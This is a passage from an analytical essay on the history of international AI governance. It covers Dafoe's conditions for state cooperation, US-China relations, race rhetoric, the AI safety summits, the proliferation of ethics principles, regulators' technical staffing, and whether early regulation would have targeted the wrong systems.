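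The weapons talks also suggest how hard it would be to agree on limits for more capable systems. Dafoe called near-term security problems "lite" versions of the ones that transformative AI might cause, and hoped that solutions to the early problems could be a foundation for solving the later ones. After more than a decade, governments have not agreed on what human control of a drone means. That is discouraging, but weapons may be an unusually hard case, because armies have a strong interest in autonomy and the talks give every participant a veto, which few forums do.

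### Technical standards

Standards are agreed specifications for how to make, test or manage something. The main international effort to set standards for AI began in late 2017, when the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up a joint committee. The United States provided its secretariat, and China was an active member. The committee first worked on definitions, data quality and ways to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy.

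ISO standards are voluntary, but they can become more important than a declaration. Members of the World Trade Organization generally have to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Large customers also write standards into contracts. A rule agreed on by engineers may therefore affect companies that have never read the OECD principles.

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, a researcher at GovAI, argued that standards could spread safe practices between countries and let developers show rivals that they were being careful. But he found that existing standards work mainly aimed to make markets efficient or address ethical concerns. Nobody was writing standards for safety in fundamental AI research, and few of the people worried about advanced AI were taking part.

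The IEEE, an international engineers' association, came closer to the subject. It published drafts of a long guide to ethical AI in 2016 and 2017, each with a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, but the final edition in 2019 did not include that chapter. This guide was also written by volunteers, and no government had agreed to any of it.

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Accredited auditors can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The auditor examines how a company assigns responsibility and reviews risks, which is useful but does not establish that a particular model is safe. Developers still lack a settled test for model safety, and standards committees normally write down established industry practice.

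### The conditions for cooperation

So governments could agree on AI, as long as they gave up nothing by doing so. Dafoe tried to work out what a more demanding agreement would need. He was writing in August 2018, before most of these agreements existed, and offered six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI:

1. They all see a strong interest in an agreement, because the risks of failing to cooperate or the gains from cooperating are large, and acting alone brings little benefit.
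2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They broadly agree on what an agreement should look like and what counts as complying with it. This is easier if the agreement is simple, appealing and stable.
4. Everyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A state does not risk much if another one cheats. For example, a cheat might need a long time to gain a usable advantage, the technology might favour defence, or it might be clear that nothing transformative will arrive soon.
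6. States have little other incentive to cheat.

Some Cold War arms treaties met several of these conditions. Countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and a country that secretly broke a limit would have needed a long time to build enough missiles to change the balance.

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other technologies on the last four conditions. In 2018 researchers could not say what tests a very capable system should pass, so a treaty could not have specified what states should require. An inspector walking through a data centre could not have seen whether its computers were training a dangerous model or recommending videos. A laboratory that secretly ignored a pause might have gained a large lead before anyone noticed, and the temptation to do so would have grown with the expected value of advanced AI.

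He was more hopeful about the first two. States might come to believe that unrestricted racing could destroy them all and that they would gain enormously from cooperating. He also thought relations between China and the West were comparatively good. And he expected that clever technical work might make it easier to verify agreements and harder to profit from breaking them.

Some of that technical work now exists. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than lines of code. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that these chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the records from a sample of chips against what the owner declared. The scheme would need new chip features and the cooperation of the countries that make the chips, and no international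 agreement uses one like it.

Dafoe also described four kinds of international body that might help:

- an agency that sets safety standards;
- a stronger one that checks compliance and authorises members to punish violations, rather like the World Trade Organization;
- one that can enforce the rules itself;
- one that alone develops the most dangerous technology.

American officials proposed the last of these for nuclear energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Dafoe thought the first was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states can't judge whether others are complying until they share a definition of compliance. In 2019 no international body was responsible for writing that definition for advanced AI. The OECD had the members and staff to do it, but its safety principle was far too general for anyone to test a system against.

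Dafoe's list is, as he said, a set of informed guesses, and he did not rank the conditions. In the late 2010s, the biggest obstacle was probably the lack of a shared sense of danger. Governments that thought superintelligence was decades away or imaginary had no reason to consider how to verify an agreement about it. These governments never raised the subject of controlling advanced AI, so there was no attempt that could have failed for lack of trust.

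### Did relations with China stay cooperative?

Dafoe wrote that China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship compared to other international arms races". This was a modest claim, because the United States and the Soviet Union had traded very little in the early Cold War, whereas American companies in 2018 made many of their products in China, and Chinese and American researchers often wrote papers together. He also mentioned in the agenda Western complaints that China was extracting technology from foreign firms unfairly, and said that this was arguably the motive for Trump's trade war. The first American tariffs in that war had taken effect the month before.

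Relations soon got much worse. In May 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, China's leading maker of telecoms equipment. About a week later, 45 experts from seven places, including China and the United States, met in Washington to discuss where international collaboration on AI would do the most good, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Scientists were evidently still willing to talk, but in October 2019 the American government extended its restrictions to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and iFlytek, because of their alleged role in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang.

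In October 2022 the American government went further by blocking exports to China of the most advanced chips for training AI and much of the equipment for making them. AI had been one of several subjects in the dispute, but now the government was openly trying to slow China's progress in it. China later restricted exports of metals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need.

By the end of 2019, Dafoe's description was already a weak reason to expect cooperation on AI. It might still be fair as a comparison with the Cold War, since the two countries continued to trade on a huge scale.

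China and the United States reached some agreements on AI despite poor relations. In November 2023, both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain. Their official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 produced no joint commitments. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify this promise from outside, but neither leader had much reason to break it, because no president wants to let a machine make that decision.

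The Soviet Union and the United States deeply distrusted each other when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but they could monitor each other by satellite, and both feared an expensive race that neither could win. Trust is therefore probably the least essential condition on Dafoe's list. States that don't trust each other need better ways to verify compliance, and they lacked these for AI.

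### Was talk of a race harmful?

By 2018 politicians and journalists routinely described AI as a race. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and commentators in Washington pointed to China's plan to lead by 2030. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that this talk was itself dangerous.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers. Talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way, because a country that hears its rivals are racing may feel it has to join in, and because anyone who suggests cooperation or caution begins to sound naive. An actual race could lead developers to neglect safety and increase the risk of war. Finally, if a single country or company won, it could end up with far too much power. They wanted researchers to use their influence to present AI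 as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

Races have begun with a mistake before. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". After he took office, it turned out that the United States was ahead, but his government still built hundreds more missiles.

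The opposing argument is that the competition was real and that it mattered who won. China's government had publicly announced its aims and was using AI to watch its own citizens. If democracies held back, they might leave a dictatorship with the strongest armies and the power to set the world's technical rules. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018, largely took this view. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to spend much more and stay ahead of China. It also proposed that the United States seek Russian and Chinese commitments to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, so its members thought rival countries could still cooperate on some things.

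A second argument for competing is that a developer with a long lead has time to stop and test its system for safety, while one with a rival a month behind may feel that it doesn't. In the race model described earlier, a leader who knows the size of its lead takes more precautions when that lead is larger. Dafoe accepted that, if this is right, leading developers should arguably keep their methods from spreading. Supporters of export controls later made much the same argument for keeping chips from China.

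But Dafoe asked whether this conclusion was robust, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The argument also depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. A government that has spent years telling voters it must win may find it hard to slow down once it is ahead. And the country behind will try to catch up, perhaps by stealing the leader's models or taking more risks.

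An example from Dafoe's agenda counts against Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's remedy. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Eisenhower's administration was not greatly surprised. It did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the launch was unimportant, but public alarm changed American technology policy within months. If a president could not talk the country out of a race, a few academics probably could not either. Dafoe thought the closest thing to a Sputnik moment for AI had been the victories of DeepMind's Go program, mostly for people in East Asia, where the game is highly regarded.

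It is hard to tell how much the language mattered, because politicians talk about races most when they already feel they are in one. The American chip controls followed years of rivalry over trade and military power, and would probably have come whatever words people used. But the language made some options harder to defend. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and an official carrying out a plan with that name would struggle to propose a joint limit with China. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were right about that, though they offered little to a government that believed its rival would not stop.

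### Advanced AI on the agenda since 2023

The G7 agreed guiding principles for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, but it set no limits on those models and required no checks on them.

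At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. Ten governments and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November and has since run joint tests of models. The network is the closest thing so far to the safety standards agency that Dafoe had recommended, but it can't require developers or governments to do anything, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

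The summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which China and about 60 others signed. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration.

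The timing of these events is some evidence about which of Dafoe's conditions mattered most. Between 2019 and 2023, relations between the United States and China got worse, and agreements on AI remained about as hard to verify. But many more officials came to think advanced AI might be dangerous, and within a year of ChatGPT's release they said so in an international declaration. That belief was apparently enough to get governments talking, but it has not been enough to get them to agree to limits, for which the other conditions matter more.

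Britain wants to try again through the G20, whose presidency it will hold in 2027. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

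The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes the United States, China and most other large economies. It also works by consensus, and in 2019 it accepted the OECD's principles only after calling them non-binding. Independent checks will probably be the hardest part of the compact to agree on. A government can support human control of AI without changing what it does, but letting outsiders inspect its leading companies would reveal something about how far ahead or behind they are.

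## Which gaps did observers identify, and would filling them sooner have helped?

By 2019, governments, companies and charities had published dozens of sets of principles for AI, and critics complained that nobody enforced them. They also said that officials understood too little about the technology and that no institution was responsible for the most capable systems. The critics proposed remedies for all of these problems, but people in the field admitted that few were concrete.

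### Principles without enforcement

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI. No database listed such documents, so they had to find them themselves. They found 27 through web pages that linked to guidelines, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", 17 in the references of documents they already had, and 12 by watching for new ones until 23 April 2019. Companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. About 88 percent were published after 2016.

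The researchers labelled the relevant passages and sorted the labels into eleven principles. None of the principles appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

The writers agreed less than these numbers suggest. Jobin and her colleagues found that they disagreed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. To make AI more transparent, for example, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Some writers wanted larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, and others wanted people to have more control over their personal data, which would make such datasets harder to collect. It was also unclear which principle should take priority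 when two conflicted, and who should enforce them.

Of the five common principles, avoiding harm is the closest to the concerns about advanced AI. But the writers mostly understood harm as discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury, so the figure of 60 is a poor measure of how many had considered the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The OpenAI Charter and the Asilomar principles were in the sample, and their drafters had certainly considered that risk.

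The researchers read only documents in five European languages, and none of the 84 came from a Chinese organisation. This probably made little difference to the list of principles. *From What to How* (2019) includes a table comparing the principles of the OECD and the EU with a set published in Beijing in May 2019, a month after the search ended. They match fairly well, though each set uses slightly different terms.

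In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) thought it was too early to celebrate this consensus. The popular principles resembled those of medical ethics, but medicine had four things that AI development lacked. Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient. They can learn what good conduct is from their profession's long history, and hospitals use tested methods for turning principles into daily practice. Doctors also answer to courts and medical boards. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

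Mittelstadt also cited research on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering many kinds of work found that merely having a code made no discernible difference, and that codes helped only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) describes a survey which found that the AI guidelines also had no notable effect on industry practice, although they gave people a common vocabulary.

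Mittelstadt's remedies included independent audits, binding accountability, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition. He also wanted AI ethics to address whole businesses, not just individual engineers. This last point is probably the most important for advanced AI, because a company decides whether to train or release a very capable model, and taking away one engineer's licence would not stop the company.

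The comparison with medicine is also discouraging because some of medicine's most important rules followed terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on medical research came after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. People who worried about advanced AI wanted rules in place before the first disaster.

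Mittelstadt and Hagendorff both argued that principles could even do harm, because companies that promised to regulate themselves gave legislators a reason not to act. This may well have deterred legislators in some countries, but the European Union began drafting its AI Act soon after companies published their promises.

The main defence of principles is that soft law prepares the way for hard law. Governments can agree on a non-binding text quickly and revise it easily, and legislators can later copy the parts that work. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) cited legal scholars who preferred soft law for AI because attempts to write future-proof laws tend to fail. Data protection is the best precedent. In 1980 the OECD adopted non-binding guidelines on privacy, and many countries later wrote similar principles into their laws. But the EU didn't adopt its first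 data protection directive until 1995, and a 15-year wait would be far too long for advanced AI.

Principles can also give auditors a standard to check against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a way for companies to audit their own systems against their published principles before release. This partly answers the critics, because a company that breaks a specific promise will find out, but the company still chooses the promises and employs the auditors.

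Chinese and Western experts both saw the problem. In 2020 the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science published a review of the previous year with articles by 50 experts from several countries. According to Lanteigne's *Research summary* (2020), many of them mentioned the large number of principles and noted that governments were slowly moving towards firmer measures. Shine's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI* lists "operationalization" and "institutionalization" among the review's five main concerns. Firm enforcement for advanced AI took much longer. The European Commission could not use its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their makers or punish violations until August 2026.

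### Officials without technical staff

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Flynn and Farquhar, along with Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. They considered only deliberate misuse of technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, such as automated hacking, armed drones and fake videos. They left out accidents and races between developers, which they called "real, important, and urgent" but beyond their scope.

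Participants at the workshop had described a vicious circle. Officials who do not understand a technology tend to write bad rules for it. AI researchers feared that talking about misuse would damage their field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring premature regulation, so they avoided the subject, and officials learned nothing from them. The authors made four recommendations to break the circle:

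- officials should work closely with technical researchers;
- researchers should consider misuse when they choose projects, and warn the relevant people when they foresee it;
- the field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security;
- many more kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

The evidence for the circle is fairly thin, since it comes from what participants said at the workshop, but it fits Karnofsky's earlier fears about researchers' hostility to regulation. Brundage and colleagues were cautious about regulation too, and told officials not to hold back research unless the benefits of doing so were proportionate. They deliberately avoided detailed policy proposals and instead listed topics to investigate, such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

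The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described an "alarming talent deficit" in American defence and intelligence in "Technical Talent in Government", a chapter of its 2021 report. The government paid less than the private sector, hired slowly and took even longer to grant security clearances. But the commission thought the biggest obstacle was the belief, often correct, that technical people in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. It warned that agencies that relied entirely on contractors would eventually be unable to judge what they were buying.

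The commission proposed a Digital Corps in each major department, modelled on the US Army's Medical Corps, with its own rules for promotion. It also proposed a reserve of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year, and a new university to train civilian officials. These ideas were sensible for a large bureaucracy, but the commission designed them mainly to help the United States use AI and compete with China. Inspecting the most advanced models takes far fewer people, who must be very specialised.

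Such people rarely choose government. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that less than 1 percent of new American PhDs in AI do so, and that British regulators are short of technical experts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that expertise in AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, is especially scarce in government.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can overcome hiring problems. Ministers gave it an initial £100 million and freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues for private regulators, concedes that the British and American institutes had hired able experts.

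The European AI Office, which must enforce the AI Act's rules on advanced models, found it harder. It had about €46.5 million, and at least two of its staff left for the British institute in 2025. Early that year, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 employees, with only about 30 working on the Act's implementation. By 2026 the office had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a proposal to expand the unit to 100 people.

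A government trying to build such a team in 2017 would have had trouble finding people, since only about a dozen researchers worked on technical safety at the four main groups. Hiring five of them would have left far fewer people to do that research. A government could more easily have hired ordinary machine-learning engineers and let them learn about safety on the job, which would also have increased the number of people who understood the problem.

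Officials also lacked information. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, partly by paying outside researchers. It warned that without such measurements, companies could release harmful technology before governments had the tools to respond. The White House had recommended something similar in 2016, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted permanent staff and budgets, and did not rely on companies to volunteer the information.

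Recent papers still propose ways to fill these gaps. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, along with legal protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments recruit people to monitor AI and run trial inspections using satellite images and public information. The technology needed for both proposals already existed in 2018.

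### One international body or several

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation, a forum where governments could discuss AI and agree on non-binding standards. Perry and Uuk thought it could grow to cover advanced AI, though Erdélyi and Goldsmith had not designed it for that. Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and several colleagues went further in 2019, asking a UN panel for specialised agencies to coordinate national policies. A few earlier writers had called for a treaty on advanced AI itself.

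Kemp then co-wrote a more cautious assessment. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looked at what had happened when governments put trade, the environment and other subjects under one international body or divided them among many.

The World Trade Organization is the strongest example in favor of a single body. Its rules are so powerful that people who negotiate environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements, which sometimes work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Separate bodies are also expensive. Poor countries and charities cannot afford to send experts to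 every meeting, and each body has to hire its own AI specialists.

But a single body can be very slow to set up, especially if it has many members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Negotiators who want every country to join may also have to weaken the body's rules, as they did with the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could take part. A single body also gives lobbyists only one organisation to win over, although the richest can afford to influence several.

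Cihon and colleagues worried most that governments would create a bad central body and get stuck with it, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". Such a body might be too weak to achieve anything but prominent enough to block better proposals. They recommended watching the existing bodies for now. Researchers could check whether the bodies' rules conflicted, whether they worked together, and whether they filled gaps unprompted. One gap they named was that international law didn't clearly cover AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

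The existing bodies did not fill that gap until ChatGPT had alarmed governments. The safety summits, the network of institutes and a UN scientific panel then all appeared within three years. So scattered bodies could coordinate, but only after the danger had become much more obvious, and the resulting system has no power to set limits.

A central body founded in 2019 would probably not have done better. The same governments that left safety out of the Global Partnership's working groups would have founded it, and a more powerful organisation with a similar mandate might have been harder to redirect or replace.

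A small body with a narrow task would have been less risky. Cihon and colleagues mentioned one that would deal only with the most dangerous uses of AI, or only with the computing hardware behind it. It could have measured progress and reported to governments even if they agreed on nothing else.

### How a proposal gets through government

Perry and Uuk thought researchers had concentrated on what governments should do about advanced AI and paid little attention to how governments make decisions. They divided policymaking into identifying a problem and getting it on the agenda, drafting a policy, adopting it, carrying it out, and evaluating the results. Even a good proposal can fail or change beyond recognition at any of these stages.

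Their most useful idea comes from an established theory in political science. A proposal gets onto the agenda when three things come together: a problem that the public finds intolerable, a workable solution, and a favourable political mood. This opportunity, or "policy window", is usually brief, so somebody with access to decision-makers has to have the proposal ready when it opens. Bill Clinton had such an opportunity to reform American health care after winning the 1992 election, but his bill failed and the window closed.

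Advanced AI was badly suited to this process. The danger seemed remote and abstract, so few people outside a small community had reason to organise around it. Many proposals were also politically hopeless or had no practical means of achieving their aims. One researcher had suggested building a limited AI to watch the world and prevent anyone from creating superintelligence. Perry and Uuk pointed out that a legislature would first have to approve this, and that officials might later use the system for other kinds of surveillance.

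They suggested that some policies should come before others. An advisory body, for example, requires little political capital and can make later measures easier to pass. People worried about advanced AI could also work on near-term problems first, to gain contacts and credibility. This is a good answer to Flynn's case for waiting, because if access to officials takes years to build, people who wait until they know exactly what to ask for may miss their chance to influence policy.

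Perry and Uuk acknowledged that some scholars reject the division into neat stages, and they did not examine whether it applies to international agreements. The idea of a policy window is also difficult to test, because one can always explain a law's success or failure afterwards by whether a window was open. Still, ChatGPT fits the description well, because it made the problem visible and changed the political mood within months. Workable solutions were the only element that people could have prepared in the 2010s.

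### Would early rules have aimed at the wrong systems?

The best argument against earlier regulation is that few people expected language models to become the most capable AI systems. When Brundage and colleagues described recent progress in 2018, they mostly used examples from image recognition, face generation and games, and mentioned language only briefly.

People at OpenAI did not have a much clearer view. Askell, Brundage and Clark gave 80,000 Hours an interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Clark was impressed by PPO, a training method that OpenAI had used for both a robot hand and a program that played the video game Dota 2, and he thought such versatile methods would have unpredictable consequences. He was right, since OpenAI later used PPO to train ChatGPT. But identifying the method would not have enabled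 anyone to describe the product, and a law about robots and game-playing programs would not have covered it.

GPT-2 illustrates how early regulation might have gone wrong. Some people in 2019 would have supported a law restricting models as capable as GPT-2. By June 2024, anyone could train one from scratch for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Enforcing the law would then have meant policing students and hobbyists over a technology that had turned out to be fairly harmless.

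Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision in a 2024 essay. He compared predicting AI's effects to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong. According to a passage quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he had come to prefer a few policies that would be good in any future to ones designed for a particular future. He also thought that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

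Clark's judgement deserves some weight because he took part in the decision and publicly changed his mind. He also helps run a company that stricter laws would constrain. The ratchet is less reliable than he suggested, as when Trump soon revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI companies. Clark has also written, in *Import AI 410*, that many people go into AI policy because they believe AI could end the world, and that making policy on this basis is very difficult.

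His preference for robust policies is a useful test for the ideas of the 2010s, because only some of them depended on guessing correctly which kind of AI would matter.

| Early idea | Did it depend on a guess about the technology? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for milestones (White House, 2016) | Very little | GPT-3 came close to some of them in 2020 |
| Red teaming (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | No | Leading companies do it, and the AI Act requires it for the riskiest models |
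| Access through a central provider (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | No | OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way from 2020 |
| Restricting models like GPT-2 (2019) | Yes | Such models became cheap and common |
| Sorting AI by intended use (European Commission, 2021) | Yes | Negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models |

A government could also have based a rule on the amount of computation used in training. A 2018 OpenAI analysis showed that this amount had grown enormously in the largest projects since 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, was among the largest. A law requiring companies to report any project on that scale would have applied to GPT-3 in 2020, even if its drafters had never thought about language models. The threshold would have needed regular updates, but a badly chosen number would have done little damage because reporting a project takes a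 company little effort.

A bill written for the wrong AI systems can still be useful if legislators are still working on it when the right ones appear. When ChatGPT came out, the EU already had a bill, officials who understood it and negotiators who met regularly, so it could add rules for general-purpose models in about a year. If it had started from scratch in 2023, the rules would probably have arrived years later. The United States had no comparable bill, and its main response was an executive order that the next president could revoke. American politics might have prevented a law anyway, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

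Waiting also made governance harder for reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. In 2019, Newman called for early coordination between countries, and relations between China and the United States have become much worse since then. Companies have also become far richer and more influential. A reporting duty would have met less resistance when the leading laboratories were small and said they welcomed oversight. But governments in 2018 had less reason to demand one, so it is not obvious that they missed an easy opportunity.

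### What the early work left behind

The OECD's definition of AI is the clearest example of soft law that became hard law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the OECD's 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives", but added "content" to the list of a system's possible outputs and attached a list of techniques that counted as AI.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with "explicit or implicit objectives" and no list of techniques. The OECD made the same change to its own definition that November and added that an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 contains both phrases. So the EU and the OECD borrowed from each other, and the OECD could revise its text within months because no parliament had to approve the change.

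The shared definition saved the negotiators an argument, but it establishes only what counts as an AI system. The Act's rules for the most capable models depend on separate concepts, such as general-purpose models and systemic risk. The OECD principles of 2019 contain nothing like these concepts, so early soft law helped least with the part of the Act that is most important for advanced AI.

The early field probably contributed more by training people. Jade Leung, who had commented on Flynn's essay and helped found GovAI, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. The American institute chose Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as its head of AI safety in 2024. Jason Matheny left the Center for Security and Emerging Technology for a post in the Biden White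 House. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the report on malicious use, later directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre.

Irving and Christiano had built their careers in technical safety, not governance. The money donors spent on technical research in the 2010s therefore helped governments staff their institutes later, which makes the imbalance of those years look somewhat less harmful. However, there were few such researchers, and governments had to wait for them to become available. If donors had trained twice as many by 2020, the European AI Office might have found hiring easier.

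A list of successful careers can also mislead, because ambitious people interested in AI would probably have entered government after ChatGPT anyway. It is hard to know how much worse the institutes would have been without the early specialists, but their experience must have saved some time, since the British institute was testing models within months of its founding.

### Evidence that could settle the question

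Researchers could trace the origins of other parts of recent laws in the same way as the OECD's definition. If the reporting duties, testing requirements and computing thresholds of 2023 to 2026 mostly came from proposals published before ChatGPT, more such proposals would probably have helped. If officials wrote most of these rules from scratch in 2023, early policy work mattered less than its supporters think. Much of the evidence would be in published drafts and consultation responses.

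Interviews with the officials who worked on the Bletchley summit, Biden's executive order and the last year of negotiations on the AI Act would add what the documents leave out. These officials know which proposals they had available, whom they called for advice and what they looked for but could not find. They could also say whether politicians would have passed a ready-made bill or ignored it.

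Comparing countries is less promising. Britain had specialist research groups at Oxford and Cambridge for years before it founded the first AI safety institute, which suggests that early expertise helps. But it also had a prime minister with a strong personal interest in technology, and only a few governments have tried anything similar.

It would be even harder to find out whether earlier action would have made AI safer. Researchers would need to know how often advanced systems failed or nearly failed before and after each rule took effect. Governments did not collect reports of these incidents in the 2010s, so nobody can estimate the earlier rate with much confidence.
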